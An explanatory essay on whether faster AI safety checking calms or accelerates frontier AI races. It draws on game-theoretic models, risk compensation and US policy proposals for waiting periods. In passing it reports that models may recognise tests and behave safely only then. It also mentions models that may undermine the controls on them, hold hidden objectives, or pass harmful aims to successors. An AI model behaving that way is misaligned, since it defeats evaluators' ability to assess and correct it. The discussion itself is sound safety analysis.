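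OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November, consists of separate projects by four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal deployment. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other two organisations are METR and the interpretability company Goodfire.

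Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how much its findings cover.

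Both of these OpenAI projects have end dates, so neither is continuous in Charnock and colleagues' sense. They could still save time later. For example, if Transluce finds a flaw in one of OpenAI's tests, OpenAI can fix the test once and use it on every later model.

### Why some tests are getting harder to speed up

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Measurement is difficult partly because models may behave differently if they recognise a test, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models often recognise tests.

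A simple extension of the earlier formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real uses, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *a* of tests. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence becomes

*n* ≈ 3 / (*r*(1 − *a*))

Evaluators need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves safely whenever it does, they need about 30,000. Automated testing can run that many, but no number is enough if the model recognises every test, and evaluators usually don't know what share it recognises.

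Models may find it easier to recognise tests built in a hurry. AIAIAI.FYI advises software builders to make the data and tool responses in their test environments realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that the model is being tested. If a developer saves two days by using crude imitation emails, the model may notice the test, and any extra runs done in that time will then show very little about its usual behaviour.

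Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it no longer separates a capable model from a more capable one. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark itself. In March, METR (2026) reported that its own results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as its tasks saturated. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones. A developer short of time may be tempted to rely on a saturated test because it is already built and quick to run.

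Harder tests cost more and take longer to make. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of test tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. It had measured how long people took on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR's recent measurements show that the length of task models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if models can do eight-hour tasks this year, they will be able to do 64-hour tasks next year, and each person who attempts one for comparison will need eight working days.

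Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1–2 million before anyone ran it. The test would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

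Making behavioural tests faster doesn't help with claims they can't establish, such as that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu argue for examining the model's internal workings instead. They cite a blind exercise in which teams with tools for doing this did much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. But they accept that these methods aren't yet mature enough to establish such claims on their own.

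Seth and Sankarapu argue, without claiming to have proven it, that pressure to deploy quickly and compete with other countries favours simple behavioural tests over this slower work. If they are right, companies will speed up the tests that are already easiest to automate. A developer could then cut its testing from four weeks to one and have better evidence about what its model can do, but know no more about whether the model has a hidden objective.

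## Does faster checking calm a race or speed up risky releases?

In economic models, which supply nearly all the evidence, faster checking can either calm a race or speed up risky releases. A better test can lead a firm to check a system it would otherwise have released at once, or to release one it would otherwise have abandoned. When rivals are racing, faster progress on safety makes it easier for them to hold back together, but reducing the danger of moving ahead before safety catches up makes it harder.

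### A better test for a firm without a rival

In Choi and colleagues' two-period model of release timing, a test always takes the whole first period, so it can't finish early. One way to represent faster tools is to let the test catch more in the same time, which raises the test power, β. This is an interpretation, because the model doesn't include testing speed. This reading fits tests made up of many random trials. If a set of trials has a 40% chance of exposing a fault, running 4.5 times as many raises the chance to 90%.

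Suppose the firm has no rival, both periods count equally (δ = 1), and its liability for an unsafe release, L, is four times the profit it makes in one period from a safe system. The chance that the system is unsafe is λ. If the firm releases at once, it expects to earn

2(1 − λ) − 4λ

because a safe system earns a profit in both periods, and an unsafe one costs the firm its liability once. If it tests first and releases only after a clean result, it expects to earn

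(1 − λ) − 4λ(1 − β)

If a developer tests the system before release, it gives up one period's profit but pays the liability only when the test misses the fault. It can also abandon the system and earn nothing.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release at once | Test first, β = 0.4 | Test first, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.70 | 0.30 |

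With the weaker test, the firm releases the 30% system immediately. With the stronger one, it tests the system first, which cuts the chance of an unsafe release from 30% to 3%. For the 50% system, the stronger test raises that chance from zero to 5%, because the firm now releases the system if the result is clean instead of abandoning it. The firm releases the 10% system immediately in both cases.

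More generally, the stronger test makes the firm more careful with systems that have a 22–33% chance of being unsafe, and bolder with those that have a 33–71% chance. Suppose the firm's systems are spread evenly across risk levels from 0 to 100%. The stronger test raises the share it releases from 33% to 51%, but unsafe releases fall only from 5.6% to 4.7% of all systems. They would have fallen to 2.7% if the firm had used the stronger test only on systems it was already releasing. Most of the possible safety gain is lost because the firm also releases riskier systems.

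The additional releases may still be good for society. The 50% system has an even chance of being safe, and the public would never have had it without the stronger test. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm from a safe system, releasing it after a clean test is worthwhile as long as the total harm from an unsafe one is less than 30 times the firm's profit for one period. The harm is probably below that limit for a faulty scheduling assistant, but probably not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

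### A better test for two rivals

Choi and colleagues find that, with two firms, the effect of test power (β) on premature release is mostly non-monotonic, so raising β can make what they call a race to the bottom first more likely and then less likely. In this race, both firms release immediately, although they would earn more if both tested.

Suppose the two firms' systems share the same faults and have a 60% chance of being unsafe. The liability is now only one period's profit, and a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. If both release immediately, each expects to earn 0.10. If only one does, it expects to earn 0.12, while the other waits to see what happens and expects to earn 0.08. Changing the test's power affects only what the firms earn if both test.

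| Test power, β | Profit if both test | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.047 each | Both release at once, which is also more profitable for them than both testing |
| 0.85 | 0.117 each | Both release at once, although both would earn more by testing |
| 0.95 | 0.171 each | Both test if each expects the other to; otherwise both release at once |

When β rises from 0.70 to 0.85, both firms still release early, and the chance of a catastrophe stays at 60%. Both would now be better off if both tested, but a firm whose rival tests would earn 0.12 by releasing and only 0.117 by testing too. Raising β to 0.95 removes the gain from releasing while the rival tests. If both firms then test, the chance that at least one of them releases an unsafe system falls to about 6%.

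In this version of the model, a better test never gives a firm more reason to release early. Races still become more common at first, because testing becomes the better choice for the two firms together before it does for each firm individually.

Even a perfect test doesn't always stop firms from rushing to release. If the chance of a fault is 52% instead of 60%, each firm would earn 0.24 if both tested perfectly, but a firm that released while the other tested would earn 0.34. So both release, and each earns 0.22. Choi and colleagues find that in this region of the model, improving the test only makes a race to the bottom more likely.

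Reducing the first-mover advantage can lead firms to test when improving the test doesn't. In the 60% example with β at 0.85, suppose a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market instead of 80%. Releasing alone then earns it 0.08, and waiting while the rival releases earns 0.12, so each firm tests regardless of what it expects the other to do. A somewhat better test may not change how companies behave until something else, such as easier switching for customers, reduces the reward for being first.

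### When firms can change speed at any time

In the release-timing model, each firm makes one choice about testing. Real developers keep adjusting and can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper after the heads of several AI companies called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

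Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, *h*, is the rate at which disasters occur. If *h* is 0.3, the chance of a disaster in each unit of time is 26%.

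A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises, and fall at a rate γ as its rival's capability rises. (Fudenberg and Koh write β for γ, but β already stands for test power.) They look for equilibria, in which neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour. In the racing equilibrium, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level at the safety threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races, and the leader may stop to let it catch up.

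Consider two firms that are level at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − γ) than if both pace, but they face the hazard *h*. Pacing can therefore last only if

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − γ)

Now suppose a firm's rival will race whatever happens. Slowing down to the speed of safety costs the firm (1 − *g*)α in growth, because its rival's progress hurts it in either case. Racing is an equilibrium only if

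*h* ≤ (1 − *g*)α

With α = 2, γ = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.3 anywhere above the threshold, the two conditions give these results:

| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Lowest hazard at which firms can pace | Highest hazard at which firms can race | Equilibria when the hazard is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing, but not racing |

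Faster checking may raise *g* if it lets developers find and fix faults sooner. This is again an interpretation, since Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given and don't model tests. On this reading, faster checking can calm a race because a firm that stays within safe limits falls behind by less, but the improvement has to be large enough. In this example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 changes nothing. Pacing becomes possible at 0.7, and the racing equilibrium disappears above 0.85.

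Between those two values, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race whatever the firm does. The firm earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races, and 0.3396 if it keeps to the safety threshold until the rival catches up and then races. By waiting, it gains a short period without risk but loses its lead.

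Firms that have already run well ahead of safety are also much harder to slow down. They must pause until safety catches up, and the risk continues during the pause because they are still using systems above the threshold. With *g* at 0.8 and a discount rate of 3 (how much firms prefer profits now to profits later), two level firms will keep racing unless safety will catch up within about 0.04 units of time, which is about how long a racing firm's own progress takes to raise its profits by 9%.

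### Why racing can survive rapid progress on safety

In the table, crossing the threshold is immediately dangerous. Under linear risk, the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case racing can remain an equilibrium even when *g* is very close to 1.

This is because racing firms pull away from safety at a speed of only 1 − *g*. As *g* approaches 1, slowing down sacrifices less growth but also avoids less danger, and both shrink at about the same rate. With the same α and γ and a discount rate of 3, the model's equations imply that racing remains possible at any *g* as long as the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance. When *g* is close to 1, pacing is also possible if the hazard rises by at least 2 per unit.

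Faster progress on safety lowers the chance of a disaster even if the firms keep racing. Suppose the hazard rises by 3 per unit of distance and both firms race from the threshold for one unit of time. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 then lowers the chance of a disaster from 53% to 14%. Whether the firms stop racing is therefore an incomplete measure of the success of safety work.

In the model, faster checking can increase risk if it reduces the hazard instead of raising *g*. Better monitoring might reduce the hazard by catching some failures of systems that are already above the safety threshold. Suppose *g* is 0.8 and monitoring halves the constant hazard from 0.3 to 0.15. The firms could have paced with no risk at 0.3, but 0.15 is below the 0.2 needed for pacing, so they race and face a 14% chance of disaster in each unit of time. If they were already racing, however, the same monitoring would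 cut their risk from 26% to 14%.

When deciding which tools to speed up, it matters whether a check helps developers understand and fix a system before they build the next one, or makes it easier to run a system that nobody understands well. The same tool can do both, and the model doesn't establish which effect is larger for any real tool.

Part of the incentive to race also comes from a firm's own impatience, which faster checking does not reduce. Under linear risk, firms that care less about future profits are more likely to race, because most of the danger builds up later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore separates the effect of discounting future profits from the danger that firms impose on one another and from the contest for the prize.

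### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival is. In practice, companies use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival learns about the model only when the developer deploys it.

Firms can sustain pacing in this version by threatening to race if they discover that the other has stopped pacing. This threat deters less the longer discovery takes, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of 1 − *g* for each unit of time before discovery and keeps that lead after its rival starts racing too.

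With α = 2, γ = 1, a hazard of 0.3 and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag at which firms can still pace is:

- 0.10 units of time if *g* is 0.75;
- 0.31 units if *g* is 0.80;
- 0.94 units if *g* is 0.84.

If *g* is at least 0.85, the hazard is high enough relative to the gain from racing that firms can pace however long the lag is. If *g* is below 0.7, they can't pace even with a very short lag. Hidden models therefore matter most when *g* is between these values, and faster progress on safety makes a given amount of secrecy less harmful.

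This gives another reason to want quicker checks. A four-week check before release also delays rivals' knowledge of a new model by four weeks, unless the developer discloses what it has. A shorter check would shorten that lag, which could make it easier for companies to trust one another. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss the length of checks, but they do suggest disclosure, for example by having METR or another embedded evaluator track a company's internal research. If the evaluator promptly reported progress to rivals, the developer could test for as long as it needed without hiding anything.

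The lag in their model is simpler than the real one. In their model, an unreleased AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody, but a real one can speed up the developer's research or, as in the Hugging Face break-in, cause harm during a test. Faster release would also not reveal AI models that the company never intends to release.

Disclosure can make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study states racing to use a dangerous military technology. When states learn one another's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The paper finds that making capabilities public is less risky than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. An evaluator's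 report that two AI companies are equally capable could therefore reassure them if they expect many more rounds of competition, but alarm them if they think the next model will decide the race.

### Risk compensation

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) applied this idea, known as risk compensation, to competing states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the states aren't already using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages the states to start using them, which offsets some of the safety gain and can even reverse it.

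If the two states are only moderately adversarial, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly adversarial and the weaker state is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble on overtaking its rival. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk. Helping a competitor check its systems could therefore have different effects depending on why it was taking risks.

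A simple example shows how safety work can increase danger even without a rival. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a developer chooses a level of capability *C* after other people have done an amount of safety work *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer values a successful outcome at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. It chooses *C* to maximise

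e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that would be negative. Suppose *k* is 1 and the developer has no use for a capability above 3:

| Safety work, *S* | Capability chosen, *C* | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 12 | 3 | 78% |

The developer does not build the system if little safety work has been done. More safety work makes the system worth building, so the total risk rises even though any given system is safer. Once the developer has all the capability it can use, further safety work reduces the risk. Aviation followed a similar path. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so the first safety improvements probably led to more crashes. After flying became common, further improvements made each flight much safer without encouraging pilots to be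 much more reckless.

The developer in the example gains because it values what the system can do, but people who care more about avoiding a catastrophe, or get less from the system, may be worse off. The result also assumes that the developer knows the true risk. If *S* is 2 but a quick test makes the developer think it is 4, it chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61% to 22%. An unreliable test can therefore do more damage than an accurate one that also leads to bolder choices.

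Competition strengthens risk compensation because a company can use the safety gain to overtake its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a companion model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues, in which each company trades safety against performance. In this model, a breakthrough can make every system safer at the same level of performance, but companies may respond by choosing higher performance until the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

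The effect changes at the model's performance boundary, where improving performance further is prohibitively expensive. Companies already at the boundary can't use a safety gain to move faster, so it always reduces risk. Companies some way short of it may offset a small safety gain by moving faster, but a large enough gain takes them to the boundary, and any gain beyond that makes everyone safer. Safety tools therefore help most reliably when the companies using them were already reckless.

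Risk compensation can offset the entire safety gain in this model, but a net increase in risk is much less likely. Modeling Cooperation explains that a net increase requires the safety improvement to work at every level of performance, as well as a particular rule for deciding who wins the race. It considers these assumptions so restrictive that the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research helps companies push the boundary outwards, which would allow some further risk compensation.

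These are all models of safer technology, whereas a check only provides information. If it finds a fault, the developer has a reason to be more careful. In a comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader argued that much technical safety work, including evaluations, helps people agree on how dangerous a system is. That makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead while others wait. Faster checking would then calm a race by bringing developers' beliefs closer together. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh include this effect, because the firms in their models already agree about the risk.

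### Which effect is likely to win for AI?

Risk compensation is likely to be strongest when safety concerns are holding developers well below what they could otherwise build or sell. *Notes on risk compensation* said this was not yet true of AI but might become so as systems became more useful and more dangerous. Events in 2026 suggest a move in that direction: Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A tool that quickly cleared such models would bring them to the public sooner. This might be good if the tool was right, but a missed fault would matter most in these models. A better test would erode little caution around an ordinary update that the company was going to release anyway.

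The effect also depends on how companies use the time they save. The only direct evidence from AI comes from a few cases. In 2025, OpenAI credited automation for its shorter testing, but it had also left out some tests it had committed to run. That looks more like using the saved time to release sooner than using it to fill gaps in testing. But this is one company, and nobody outside it knows how long the release would have taken without automation. Hiring more reviewers sped up drug approvals without a measured rise in harm, but drug companies couldn't respond by skipping a trial, whereas AI developers can skip tests.

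A faster test calms a race only if it also catches more problems, and for AI that depends on the kind of problem. Extra trials should raise β for faults that appear at random, but may add almost nothing for hidden objectives. If developers treated a clean result as equally reassuring in both cases, faster checking could make them overconfident about hidden objectives, the risk they understand least. No one has published before-and-after measurements of β that would show whether automation has made tests more powerful or only faster.

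Nobody has measured the first-mover advantage for AI or the correlation between companies' risks either, though there is some evidence about the correlation. Choi and colleagues cite 2022 research which found that developers had adapted most leading language systems from a few foundation models, so a single fault could spread to many products. This is good evidence that companies building on the same model share risks. Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models, so it is weaker evidence about them, though similar methods could still produce similar faults. Evaluators could estimate the correlation by running the same tests on both companies' models and checking how often they fail in the same way.

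In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the most important unknown is whether safety is advancing nearly as fast as capability. There is no common scale for measuring the two, so any value of *g* for AI would be a guess. The recent signs are mostly bad. METR finds that models are improving rapidly, and the UK AI Security Institute finds that they are getting harder to monitor. Claude's software proofs show that some safety work can speed up enormously, but this does not yet extend to work on models' own behaviour. If *g* is low, companies would keep racing even if checking became modestly faster, though the faster checking might still reduce the damage.

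Pacing also requires companies to respond to one another, and there is some evidence that people do. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to take risks after their rival had done so, and a small set of strategies that depended on the rival's moves could reproduce the players' behaviour. Such behaviour can support mutual restraint as well as a race. But AI companies, unlike the players, can hide their latest move for months. The embedded evaluators who started work at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 could reduce that secrecy, but so far companies have limited what they reveal. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's report on its research, and a rival would need that kind of information to tell whether Anthropic was holding back.

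## Would a waiting period that binds everyone remove the pressure?

If every developer had to wait before using or releasing a new model, a careful developer could run its tests during the wait without falling behind. That would remove much of the pressure to cut testing short, but developers would still gain from training the next model sooner. The main federal measures in the United States are voluntary and set no minimum wait. Several people proposed binding waits in late 2026, and the available estimates suggest these waits would delay the most advanced AI by a few months.

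### What a common wait changes

Suppose company A finishes training a model 20 days before company B, and proper safety tests take 30 days (all figures are invented). If only A runs the tests, it releases its model 10 days after B. If a law makes both companies wait 60 days after training, A can run the tests during the wait and keep its 20-day lead. Skipping the tests would not let A release any sooner.

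The law protects only tests that fit inside the wait. With a wait of *w* days and tests that take *c* days, testing costs a company

max(0, *c* − *w*)

days of its lead. Tests that take 80 days would still cost A 20 days. The law also doesn't stop A from extending its lead by training faster. If A finishes training 10 days earlier, it will be 30 days ahead instead of 20, with or without the wait.

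### Three companies in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much more slowly companies would develop AI under a common rule. It follows three companies from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its models more powerful. A catastrophe at any of the companies would destroy the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to it by 2.5.

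| What the companies do | Share of computing power for capability research | Time to the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All follow a rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the common rule that suits them best | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

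The companies race because each one gains more from speed than the group does. Let V be the danger that one more month of delay removes if all three companies accept it. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).) Under a common rule, the delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning. Its only cost is that the payoff comes a month later, which Gan values at 0.25%. The group should therefore accept the delay if

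V > 0.25%

A company that delays alone removes only a third of that danger, because its rivals carry on. Its odds of winning also get worse, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected payoff. It should delay only if

V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%

so V has to exceed about 8.3%, or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

In Gan's model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down a little too, but the chance of catastrophe falls by only 27% as much as under the common rule. The model may understate what one company can achieve, because its companies respond only to their odds of winning. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can also influence its rivals through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies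 then become much more interested in the practice. But rivals can copy a safety practice more easily than they can give up months of progress.

### What drives the 18 and 69 months

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range. If the chance is 25% when the companies race, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

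Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if companies raced that hard, but it can't show how hard real companies race.

The 69-month figure depends heavily on how much safety researchers learn while development is slow. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger of every later stage by about 64%. If researchers learned nothing, a delay would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow development.

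The delay also costs the companies little, because the model leaves out their income from customers along the way. It leaves out foreign competitors and benefits to the public too, and it assumes that the danger ends at the final stage. The companies still reach that stage with only 0.06% of their computing power because the total amount doubles every six months. By the end, 0.06% of the total is more than three times as much as 50% was at the start.

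Gan's common rule limits research directly, which a waiting period does not. A wait of a few months would be a much weaker measure.

### What is in force in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of some AI models. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* by the law firm Taft. Taft quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

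The 30 days are therefore a maximum for the government's access, not a minimum wait for the developer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. If a developer takes part, the public may wait longer than 30 days, because general release usually follows a period with the trusted partners, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains.

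Outsiders can't tell which models the order covers because agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency set the threshold through a classified process. The threshold is based on advanced hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might fall below it.

The White House went through the detailed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president on 9 September to release the framework.

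On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board.

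Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Its text raises the possibility of turning these steps into law later, but it has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish audit results and sets no limit on speed, according to Gan. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

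In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit don't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Audits can still make the race safer. If they led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which is a form of risk compensation. With the same safety effort and a common speed limit, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

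### Has any release been delayed?

The government does seem to have delayed at least two releases in 2026, but not through the August framework. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic withdrew Fable for a time. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go only to a small group of business customers at first, according to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*

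Both cases came before the White House presented its framework to the companies. The strongest measure the government used, export controls, is legally binding and isn't part of the voluntary review. No public evidence shows that the 30-day review has delayed a model. The framework's secrecy makes this hard to check, since a company could take part without saying so.

Companies chose other delays themselves, including OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In Gan's model, such restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule.

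### Proposals for a common pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Several more detailed proposals followed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. In one version, outside assessors would estimate the risk at each company and the government would cap it. The project guessed that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Another idea is to let companies use AI for AI research only if they trained it at least nine months earlier.

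By November, two of the plan's supporters, elifland and romeo (2026), slightly preferred a cap on the share of computing power that companies can spend on capability research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, they write that they would ideally combine the cap with a delay on internal use, because the cap works immediately and the delay's effects last longer. The cap is the proposal closest to Gan's common rule.

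In his first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei called for embedded evaluators at AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China. His second essay, published on 30 November, proposed legislation that would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic committed to try a 14-day wait.

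annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a stricter rule. For 10 days at first, and perhaps 90 later, a company could use a new model only for safety testing. The company would start the clock by sending an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. Changing the weights changes the code, so the auditor could check that the model the company uses later is the one it registered. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version to deal with a specific incident.

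This proposal also addresses a weakness in any rule that applies only to "significantly" better models. A company could release a series of improvements, each too small to require a wait. annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements would add up until they required another wait.

The six signatories of the Accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The meetings could become an industry standards body that agrees on common tests or waiting times. So far the companies have committed only to safety controls, and the Accord gives the meetings no power over a company that ignores the standards.

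### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. Two analyses used it to estimate how far a wait would postpone later milestones:

| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
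| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Both sets rely on the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland describes his estimates as highly uncertain and assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

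The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In his first essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

A delay of a few months could still help. In Gan's model, if all three companies cut capability research from 50% to 25% of their computing power, they reach the final stage about four months later and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. This is only a rough guide to the effect of a 60-day wait, because a wait would slow research in a different way.

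### Why a rule on public release is not enough

A rule that delays only public release lets companies keep using their new models internally, so the race to build the next ones continues.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a binding waiting period could make AI more dangerous. If a company uses an AI with harmful aims to do its research, that AI may pass those aims on to its successor. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying public release would also give governments and outside researchers less time to understand what AI can do. The AI Futures Project therefore tentatively recommends against such delays unless companies also slow development and internal use.

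It accepts that a public delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, because criminals can't get the model. How much this matters depends on the model. The project thought that Claude Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. Holding back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be easier to justify.

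The gap between internal and public models is already noticeable. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's report on Anthropic to compare the company's best internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research.

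Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a model should be available to the public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Otherwise, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because preparing a public release takes work that a company could put into its next model. He also argues that a company that thinks a model is too dangerous for the public shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one.

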